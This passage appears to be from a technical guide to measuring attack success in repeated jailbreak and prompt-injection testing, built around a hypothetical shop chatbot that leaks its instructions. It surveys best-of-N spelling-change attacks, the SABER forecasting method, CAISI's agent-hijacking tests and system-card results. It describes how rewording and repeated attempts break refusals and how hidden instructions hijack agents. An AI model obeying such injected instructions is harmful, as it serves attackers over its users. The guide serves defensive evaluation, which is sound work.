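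A retry rule can't settle whether a 1% leak rate is acceptable. If it isn't, blocking the unchanged chatbot was correct, and letting it through in the other two-thirds of runs was the mistake. If it is, the shop should build that limit into the rule. For example, it could run each of the 40 tests ten times and block the version if it finds nine or more leaks in the 400 attempts. This would block a chatbot with a 1% leak rate on every test about 2% of the time, and one with a 3% rate about 85% of the time. The target calls would cost $3.20.

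A gate can also have a third outcome besides pass and fail, which is inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues point out that a confidence interval entirely on one side of a threshold supports a decision, while one that crosses it is inconclusive. In that case the shop could order more attempts, as long as it set the rule for this beforehand.

### Screening once and repeating the failures

A staged design runs every test once and then repeats only those that leaked. In the example with a mean p of 9.1%, a screen of 1,000 tests would find about 91 leaks. Repeating those tests twenty times each brings the total to 2,820 calls, compared with 21,000 for running every test 21 times. This is an efficient way to find reliable exploits, since a test that works 90% of the time has a 90% chance of reaching the second stage.

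The first stage misses most of the weaker attacks, because they usually fail on a single attempt. In the example, the 909 tests that didn't leak still have an average p of 7.4%, so if the shop ran them all again, about 67 would leak.

The repeated tests have the opposite bias. Tests with a high p are more likely to reach the second stage, so the average p of the 91 is about 26%, nearly three times the average of the suite. The shop can't report that as its attack success rate. Retesting the 91 can also make a useless fix look good, since only about 24 of them will leak on the next attempt even if nothing changes.

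The shop can avoid both errors by taking its overall rate from the first stage and using the second only to describe individual tests. It can also repeat a random sample of the tests that passed. If it repeats 100 of the 909, each one stands for about nine tests, and weighting them accordingly gives an unbiased average from the second stage. The sample also gives some idea of how many weak attacks the screen missed. But an ordinary confidence interval doesn't fit this design, and Cheng and colleagues note that their guarantee needs a separate argument when earlier results determine which tests to repeat.

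### Stopping at the first leak

Many attack tools stop as soon as they succeed. This doesn't change ASR@N, because one success is enough for a test to count as succeeding within N attempts, and the definition that Nguyen and colleagues use explicitly allows it. But stopping early distorts the average success rate.

Suppose the shop has two tests, one that leaks half the time and one that never leaks, and it repeats each test until the first leak, up to ten attempts. The true average leak rate is 25%. The leaky test will usually stop after one or two attempts, while the safe test will use all ten. If the shop divides the expected number of leaks by the expected number of attempts, it gets about 8%, because the safe test contributes most of the attempts. If it calculates a rate for each test and then averages the two, it gets 35% on average, because half the time the leaky test stops after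 a single attempt and the shop records its rate as 100%.

Running a fixed number of attempts avoids the bias that comes from stopping at a leak. A tester who wants to stop early can instead wait for several leaks and correct for the stopping rule. If testing stops at the third leak, on attempt T, then 2/(T - 1) is an unbiased estimate of p, the probability of a leak on each attempt. If the third leak comes on attempt 21, this estimate is 10%, whereas dividing 3 by 21 gives 14%.

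When the shop only needs to decide whether to pass or block a chatbot, it can use a sequential test and check the result after every attempt. Abraham Wald developed the standard method in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to pass a chatbot with a 1% leak rate and block one with a 5% rate, with about a 5% risk of error either way, and picks a new test at random for each attempt. The chatbot's score starts at zero. Each leak adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, and each refusal subtracts ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.041. The chatbot passes if the score falls to -2.94 and fails if it rises to 2.94.

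A chatbot that never leaks passes after 72 attempts, and one that leaks twice in its first few attempts fails immediately. If the true leak rate is 1%, reaching a decision takes roughly 110 attempts on average, compared with about 180 for a fixed run with similar error rates.

The shop should still budget for a long run, because the score can stay near zero for a long time when a chatbot's rate is between 1% and 5%. The length of multi-turn attacks is also uncertain, since a conversation may leak on its second message or only on its tenth. Cheng and colleagues show that when the deciding event comes only at the end, unfinished conversations give no information about the outcome. If its spending limit is strict, the shop must therefore reserve enough money to finish every conversation it starts.

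## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

The garden shop can perhaps afford a hundred attempts per test, but an attacker with a simple script can make thousands. At $0.008 per target call, running a suite of 159 tests costs about $127 with 100 attempts per test and about $12,700 with 10,000. The shop therefore wants to use a much smaller run to forecast ASR@N, the share of tests with at least one success in N attempts.

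### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attacker can gain from repeated attempts alone. The attack randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, keeping it readable, and sends it to the target model. If the model refuses, the attack starts again from the original request with new random changes. It needs no access to the model's internals and does not use earlier refusals to choose the next changes.

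"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested models on 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 altered versions of each. The researchers checked by hand every answer that the automatic judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one request (0.6%) when each was sent once in its original wording. With altered wordings, it complied with 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, while GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

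Success depended on the altered wording as well as the number of attempts. When Hughes and colleagues sent GPT-4o 500 altered versions of each request, it complied with 56% of the requests, 22 times the share when they sent each plain request 500 times. An altered prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so the attack usually found wordings that raised the chance of success without making it reliable.

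Success grew along a regular curve, which Hughes and colleagues described with a power law:

-log(ASR@N) = a × N^(-b)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the results. With b = 0.3, for example, a success rate of 41% at 100 attempts would grow to 64% at 1,000 and 80% at 10,000. Forecasts made by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolating to the end of the run (10,000 attempts for text, 7,200 for images and audio) were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for models that ended with high attack success rates.

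A thousand attempts per test is still a lot for the garden shop. The curve also comes from observation alone, so it doesn't explain why success grows faster for one attack than for another.

### Why the average success rate overstates the growth

The explanation is how p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies from test to test. The beta distribution is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean α/(α + β). A small α puts p close to zero for many tests. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the distribution matches the tests in the previous section, which had a mean p of 9.1%.

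If p follows this distribution, the share of tests that are still unbroken after N attempts is a product of N fractions:

4/4.4 × 5/5.4 × 6/6.4 × …

Each fraction is the share of the unbroken tests that withstand the next attempt. The fractions rise towards 1 because attacks break the easier tests early, so the tests that remain are harder to break.

| Attempts (N) | ASR@N when p varies | ASR@N if every test had a p of 9.1% | Average p of the tests still unbroken |
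|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | nearly 100% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | nearly 100% | 0.04% |

The third column applies 1 - (1 - p)^N to the average p. When tests differ in difficulty, this overstates ASR@N for every N above 1. The formula subtracts 9.1% of the remaining tests with each attempt, but attacks tend to succeed on the easiest tests first, so the average p of the remaining tests falls below 9.1%.

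The same arithmetic makes a defence look better on one attempt than on a hundred. If a new filter halves p for every test, the single-attempt rate falls from 9.1% to 4.5%, but ASR@100 falls only from 74% to about 66%. This is because a hundred attempts against the filtered chatbot succeed about as often as fifty did before.

### Forecasting with SABER

A tester can just as easily make the opposite error and underestimate the success rate. This happens if the tester takes the share of successes on each test as its p, applies 1 - (1 - p)^N to each test separately, and averages the results. In the example, 26% of the tests would show no success in 100 attempts. These tests all get a p of zero, as if they could never break, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 74% when the true figure is 89%.

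In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER ("scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk"), a method that avoids both errors. The tester makes n attempts at each test, regenerating the attack each time, and records the number of successes, k.

The next step is to find the α and β that make these counts most likely. If p follows a beta distribution, the chance of k successes in n attempts is

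C(n, k) × B(k + α, n - k + β)/B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and B is the beta function, which statistical software provides. This is the beta-binomial distribution. Under it, a test with no successes in 100 attempts counts as evidence of a low p, but not as proof that p is zero.

For large N, the long product of fractions simplifies to a scaling law:

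1 - ASR@N ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(-α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the constant in front is 1.69, and the law gives an attack success rate of 89% at 1,000 attempts. A larger α means faster growth. After each tenfold increase in attempts, a fraction 10^(-α) of the previously unbroken tests remains unbroken, which is 40% when α is 0.4 and 10% when α is 1. One passage in the paper reverses the relationship between α and growth, although the formulas have it right.

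The tester can also eliminate the constant. The run has already measured ASR@n, and dividing the law for N attempts by the law for n attempts gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 - (1 - ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator, and it did best in most of their experiments. In the example, ASR@100 is 73.6%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 - 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or 89.5%. The exact figure is 89.4%. Microsoft's *SABER* is a free Python package that does these calculations.

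### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The first attack makes random spelling changes, as Hughes and colleagues did. The second, ADV-LLM, adds an ending written by a specially trained model. The third, Jailbreak-R1, uses a reasoning model to rewrite the request. HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4.1 mini, which was given written criteria, scored the answers.

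The researchers tested 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. For each one, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then forecast it using only 100 of those attempts per request, drawn at random, and repeated this five times.

On average, the anchored forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats each test's observed share as its p. The February 2026 revision by Feng and colleagues gives 1.66 in its abstract but 1.25 in its introduction. The abstract's figure is correct, because the 12 individual errors average 1.66.

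Some of these forecasts were easy, because the attack had already succeeded on nearly every request within 100 attempts. The largest error was for random spelling changes against GPT-4.1 mini, which was also the judge. The forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. A shop that uses the method to decide whether its chatbot is safe enough should allow for this, because underestimating an attack's success is more dangerous than overestimating it.

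The formula can also be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In the example, reaching 95% would take about 6,400 attempts per test. In three trials with 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues forecast that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These trials hardly test the method at long range, because all the true numbers are less than two and a half times the 200 attempts already made.

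### When the weaker attack overtakes the stronger one

The ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, ADV-LLM had a higher single-attempt success rate than random spelling changes. By 15 attempts the spelling changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

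The fitted distributions explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, which gives a mean p of 27%. Because both parameters are below 1, the distribution is concentrated at both ends, so many requests succeed nearly every time and many others almost never do. According to the fit, about 26% of the requests have a p below 0.1%. For the spelling changes, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14, which gives a mean p of only 15%. But just 11% of the requests have a p below 0.1%, so repeated attempts eventually succeed on more of them.

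A quick mode with one attempt per test would therefore make ADV-LLM look like the more serious attack. That ranking would be wrong for the garden shop, where attackers can keep trying. If the shop can include only one of the two attacks in its suite, it should compare them at roughly the number of attempts it expects an attacker to make.

### Are the attempts really different?

Both the beta-binomial fit and the scaling law treat the attempts at a test as independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that ASR@N describes a persistent attacker only if the N attempts differ, which requires randomness in the attack, the target or its defences. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct answers in each test by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. With a fixed seed and a fixed prompt, the ratio could be close to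 zero.

A high score doesn't show that each answer adds information, because answers can differ in wording and still get the same verdict for the same reason. For example, if every answer opens with the same refusal, differences in how the answers end add no information.

Resending one wording is also less productive than trying new ones, because that wording may be bad. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) separately varied the number of wordings and the number of times each was resent, using open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The resulting model of the attack implies that a few resends of each wording work about as well as the same number of new wordings, but that further resends help less. For the two Qwen chat models in the study, the returns start to diminish at roughly six to nine resends.

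The assumption doesn't hold for real attackers. An attacker who reads the refusals and improves the message will do better than the forecast, but may do worse if the shop blocks an account after ten suspicious messages.

When the shop needs ASR@N only for an N no larger than the number of attempts it has already made, it doesn't have to assume a beta distribution. For a test with k successes in n attempts, the chance that a random selection of N attempts contains at least one success is

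1 - C(n - k, N)/C(n, N)

If two of a test's ten attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of three attempts drawn at random from the ten succeeds is 1 - 56/120, or 53%. ASR@3 is the average of this chance over all the tests.

### Does success follow a beta distribution?

Feng and colleagues found that a beta distribution fitted their data in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or poor, often because too many requests almost never or almost always succeeded. The anchored forecasts were still fairly accurate in those three, partly because they start from the measured ASR@n.

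The beta distribution implies that every test breaks eventually, which may be false. If the garden shop installs a filter that deletes the code word from every answer, a test that looks for the code word can never succeed. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of the tests is unbreakable, so ASR@N levels off at 1 - π. But a tester who sees 100 failures can't tell whether p is zero or one in a million, and the difference matters more the further the tester extrapolates.

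Biroli disputes the shape of the scaling law, in which α stays the same at every N. On 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 altered versions of each, Biroli found that the equivalent exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli's alternative has fewer tests with an extremely small p than a beta distribution would, so attacks on the hard tests succeed after fewer attempts. A beta-based forecast would then be too low, which is the error Feng and colleagues saw most often.

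To compare the two, Biroli fitted both to runs of up to 100 altered versions and forecast the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. The alternative was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the beta distribution was off by about 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other. This improvement makes little practical difference on the smaller model, because the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by then the unbroken share was below 0.1%. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of the garden shop can't do, but Biroli found a similar pattern with spelling changes.

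Papers also disagree about the far end of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that injecting an adversarial prompt can change the growth from slow and polynomial to exponential. Biroli suggests that a limited set of requests can make growth look exponential. Once only one request out of 400 remains unbroken, the unbroken share can shrink only as that request's own (1 - p)^N, which is exponential. This explains the bend in Biroli's data, but those experiments used random noise and spelling changes instead of prompt injection, so Halder and colleagues could still be right about their own case.

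The fitted α and β also apply to only one combination of tests, attack, target and judge. When Feng and colleagues used a random half of the requests instead of the full set, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points. But if the shop adds fifty easy tests to its suite, the mix changes and the old forecast no longer applies. The judge matters because its false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts.

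### What five repeats, or no successes, can support

Running each test once shows only the average p, which isn't enough to forecast the success rate over more attempts. A beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 40 has the same mean as the example, 9.1%, but nearly all its tests have similar difficulty. Its ASR@100 is over 99%, compared with 74% in the example.

Even five attempts per test give only a rough forecast. Suppose the shop runs 159 tests five times each and α is really 0.4. Feng and colleagues' approximate formula for the uncertainty in α gives a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.66, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from about 66% to 98%. With 100 attempts per test, the forecast range narrows to about 87% to 92%. That range is somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the measured ASR@n as exact and the beta distribution as correct.

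When the total number of attempts is small, ten per request is often a sensible choice. In experiments by Feng and colleagues with about 800 attempts, trying 80 requests ten times each gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 to 3.5 for 159 requests tried five times or 40 requests tried twenty times. In simulations with 10,000 attempts and an unlimited supply of requests, ten attempts per request also gave the steadiest estimate of α. If the aim is instead to measure the average success rate, one attempt per request is best when adding new requests takes no extra effort.

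Small runs forecast best when the target is weak, because the fit can draw on many successes. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 93.3% of the requests within 50 attempts against GPT-4.1 mini, and the forecast from ten attempts was 93.1%. A small run against a well-defended chatbot may produce only two or three successes, all from the same test.

If no attempt succeeds, the fit can't estimate α, and the anchored formula can return anything from 0% to nearly 100% depending on the value someone enters. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.3% for every test. A run of 159 tests with five attempts each would find no successes about 9% of the time, yet 1,000 attempts per test would break 95% of the tests. The shop can still calculate the zero-failure bound for a single attempt, but it can't conclude from a run with no successes that a persistent attacker would rarely succeed.

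One alternative in such cases is to estimate how many answers a model will produce before an unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) does this with survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. Another is to forecast from the most extreme results in a sample.

### Results from CAISI

Official testers have begun to report repeated attempts too. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read, and the agent carries them out. The tests used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace from ETH Zurich.

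CAISI chose five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a downloaded program and stealing files for ransom. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each attack, 80% had succeeded at least once. If every attack had a 57% chance of success per attempt, nearly all would have succeeded by then, so the remaining fifth must have been much harder. Even an attack with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time.

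A better attack made a larger difference in the same project. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for this model, success on tasks they had set aside for testing rose from 11% to 81%. Testers therefore can't learn how well a new attack would work by repeating an old one many times.

Twenty-five attempts are also few compared with what a large, determined group can make. In a public hijacking competition that CAISI later helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, an average of about 19,000 per model, spread over many scenarios.

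### Results in developers' system cards

Anthropic now publishes prompt-injection results by number of attempts in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Like CAISI's attacks, these hide instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

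VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by type of software. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

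Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates from the July 2026 card for Opus 5. The rate rose from 0.5% with one attempt to 5.5% with 15 for Opus 4.8, and from 0.2% to 2.0% for Opus 5.

The table compares the reported figures with the result of putting the single-attempt rate into 1 - (1 - p)^N.

| Target | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Success if every test had the same p |
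|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect prompt injection | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, indirect prompt injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

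The reported success is lower in every row, as expected when tests differ in difficulty. The rows can't be used to rank the models because the attacks and software differ.

A beta distribution doesn't fully explain the Opus 4.5 results either. One that matches the figures for one and ten attempts would give about 85% at 100 attempts, well above the reported 63%. Some of the scenarios may be almost unbreakable with these attacks, or later attempts may have been too similar to earlier ones. This forecast would have been too high, whereas most of the SABER forecasts were too low.

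Safeguards can change attack success rates as much as a new model does. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. That is a reduction of about 70%, but it may not be the same after 100 attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are independent samples of what a browser agent will encounter, the 95% upper bound on the share in which these attacks would succeed is 2.3%. This is a strong result, but it does not show that the problem is solved. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

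OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 does not give success rates for repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer OpenAI models. The figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. These are a competitor's measurements, and OpenAI might have chosen different settings.

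If the attempts are independent and the measured rates are accurate, Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol at 15 attempts would still hold at 100, even though rankings can change with the number of attempts. Attack success can't fall as attempts increase, so Sol's rate would stay at 20% or more. Opus 5's rate would grow fastest if all its tests had the same p, and even then it would reach only 12.6% at 100 attempts. Under these assumptions, Opus 5 can't lose its lead before about 165 attempts.

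## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A test run can miss a rare failure for two reasons. The garden shop may have the right message in its suite, but the chatbot leaks only once in every 50,000 attempts with it. Or the suite may lack a message that works nine times out of ten but that only one attacker in 50,000 thinks of. Either way, a run of a thousand attempts will almost certainly show no failures, and its zero-failure bound of 0.3% will be more than a hundred times the true rate. For the first kind of failure, the shop needs to know more about how the chatbot answers each prompt, and for the second, it needs to know something about prompts it has never tried.

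### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test collection, to five open-weight models without adding any attack. For each request, they sampled one answer at temperature 0 and 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A classifier built for StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

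| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests with a harmful answer rose from five to about 232 for Llama 3.1 8B and from one to 56 for Olmo 3. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5, but after 1,000 samples it failed on more.

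The two columns also differ in temperature, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. The last column includes any request with even one harmful verdict in 10,000, so it is sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. These are small models, and larger ones may fail less often. But the results show that a refusal on one attempt is weak evidence about the next 10,000. Even the requests that Olmo 3 never answered harmfully could have a failure rate of up to 0.03%, by the rule of three.

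This kind of test would also cost the garden shop about $25,000 per model, because it takes 3.13 million answers at $0.008 each. If a request fails once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who makes 10,000 attempts will still miss the failure 90% of the time.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare failure from far fewer answers than sampling the target model directly. The tester draws answers from a second model that fails more often, then scales down each failure according to how much more likely the second model was than the target to write it. Angell and colleagues make this second model by altering the target's internal activations while it writes, so that it refuses less often.

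The estimate of the target's failure probability is

(1/k) × sum of (h × P/Q) over all k answers

where k is the number of answers drawn from the weakened model and h is the judge's verdict on an answer, 1 or 0. P is the probability that the target would have written exactly that answer, and Q is the probability that the weakened model would. Software calculates P and Q by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the answer's tokens, one after another.

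For example, suppose the garden shop's chatbot can leak its instructions in two ways. It prints them in French 0.08% of the time and as a poem 0.02% of the time, so p is 0.1%. A weakened version does each of these 10% of the time. Every French leak from the weakened version then has a weight of 0.0008/0.1, or 0.008, and every poem has a weight of 0.002. If 100 answers from the weakened version include 11 French leaks and 8 poems, the estimate is

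(11 × 0.008 + 8 × 0.002)/100 = 0.104%

A hundred answers from the chatbot itself would contain no leak about 90% of the time. The shop would need about 17,000 such answers to get an equally precise estimate.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the weakened version rarely produces one kind of leak. Suppose the chatbot also leaks as a numbered list 0.05% of the time, but the weakened version does so only 0.01% of the time. In 99% of runs, the 100 answers will contain no such list, and the estimate will be about 0.1% instead of the true 0.15%. In the other 1%, one list with a weight of 5 will push the estimate above 5%. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester who does only one will probably get an estimate that is too low.

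In practice, importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by less than in the invented example, because real harmful answers vary in many more ways. Angell and colleagues found that their weighted estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report estimating probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 answers. They also tested two sets of 20 harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. On these questions, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most when failures were rare.

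The comparison on harmful requests excluded any request with no failure in 10,000 direct answers, which for Olmo 3 removed about four-fifths of the collection. The comparison therefore supports the method for failures that direct sampling can also find, given enough money, but not for much rarer ones. One published estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by sampling. It is safer to read such a figure as "very small" than as a measurement.

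Importance sampling of this kind also requires access to the model's weights, so the model's developer can use it, as can anyone testing an open-weight model, but a customer who pays for each call can't.

### Sampling only from the target

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use the weakened model. It pauses all the answers at intervals while the target is writing them, copies some of the promising beginnings and drops some of the others.

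Suppose the garden shop starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 1/100. After one word, 95 begin with "Sorry" and five with "Voici". The method might then keep 50 of the refusals and copy the five French openings until there are 50 of them. The refusals share a weight of 0.95, and the French openings share a weight of 0.05, or 0.001 each. If ten of the French openings lead to leaks, the estimated leak rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. Without the copying, the 100 answers would have contained one leak on average, and often none.

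Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using five runs of 1,024 answers each. In three categories of harmful request, the average estimate from the earlier method was off by 31%, 44% and 129% of the true rate, while the best version of the new method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%.

This is weak evidence against importance sampling, because the failures weren't very rare. Their rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, so 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27, 39 and 3 failures. By the standard formula, the average of five ordinary runs would typically be off by about 7%, 6% and 22%, which are smaller errors than either method produced. In two of the three categories, the model that was supposed to fail more often than the target actually failed less often, so the comparison may understate how well the earlier method can work.

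A fairer test used a rarer failure, in a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 stories. The new method's best settings gave a modest gain, doing about as well as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples, but they use the model's internal representations to choose promising beginnings. A simpler version uses only the judge's score of the unfinished text, but its errors on Llama were 32%, 46% and 61%.

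The new method does have an advantage when the tester changes the definition of a failure after the run. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the second model had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The versions of the new method that use internal representations were still off by no more than about 2%.

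### How much rewording changes a rare failure

A precise estimate for one wording of a request can be far off for another. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

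One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering the original wording harmfully. The worst of the 25 rewordings raised that to 19%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked it by sampling directly. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate.

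| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

Some of the rewordings may also have made the request milder. In one published example, a customer wants to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording leaves out the trick. Angell and colleagues judged that the rewordings generally kept the same meaning, but a tester who repeats the experiment should read the worst ones before drawing conclusions.

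For the garden shop, this is a strong argument against repeating one message many times. If the original wording works once in a million attempts, 100 repeats have a 0.01% chance of finding a leak. If one of 25 rewordings works 19% of the time, four attempts at each, also 100 calls, have a 57% chance of finding that weakness. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern with random spelling changes, but the changes here were ones that ordinary users might make without intending to attack the model.

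### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A tester who has estimated p for many prompts can use those estimates to make predictions about prompts that nobody has sent yet. Suppose 2 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts have a p above 10%. If new prompts come from the same source, the chance that at least one of the next 500 has a p above 10% is 1 - 0.998^500, or 63%.

Angell and colleagues tested this calculation on their 7,725 rewordings. They made a forecast from 30% of them, and it agreed well with the results on the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would usually have been in both groups, which makes this an easier test than forecasting for new requests.

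The calculation also fails when no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, because it then gives a chance of zero for any number of new prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, avoids this problem by extrapolating. Its method forecasts how dangerous the worst of many new prompts will be, whereas SABER forecasts how many known tests the model will fail after more attempts.

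The method starts with p for each prompt, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. It converts each p into a score:

score = -log(-log p)

The logarithms are natural, and a higher p always gives a higher score. The next step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, once a score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of prompts above it falls approximately in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

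Suppose the shop tests 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous 1% have a p of at least 0.001, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. The score rises by 0.405 between these two points, so the line rises by another 0.405 each time the fraction of prompts shrinks by a further factor of ten.

| Most dangerous share of prompts | -log p | Score | p at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.91 | -1.93 | 0.1% |
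| 0.1% | 4.61 | -1.53 | 1% |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 3.07 | -1.12 | 4.6% |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 2.05 | -0.72 | 13% |

If attackers send 100,000 prompts from the same source, the shop should expect the worst one to work about 13% of the time. p rose tenfold between the first two rows, and extending that growth would give 10% and then 100%. Extending the growth in the score instead avoids this because p then approaches 100% only gradually.

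The same line also gives estimates of the share of prompts that will have a p above some threshold, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one failure when each of many prompts gets a single answer. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure, because many small chances add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model would answer with one particular sentence, and the researchers could calculate this probability without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

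Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

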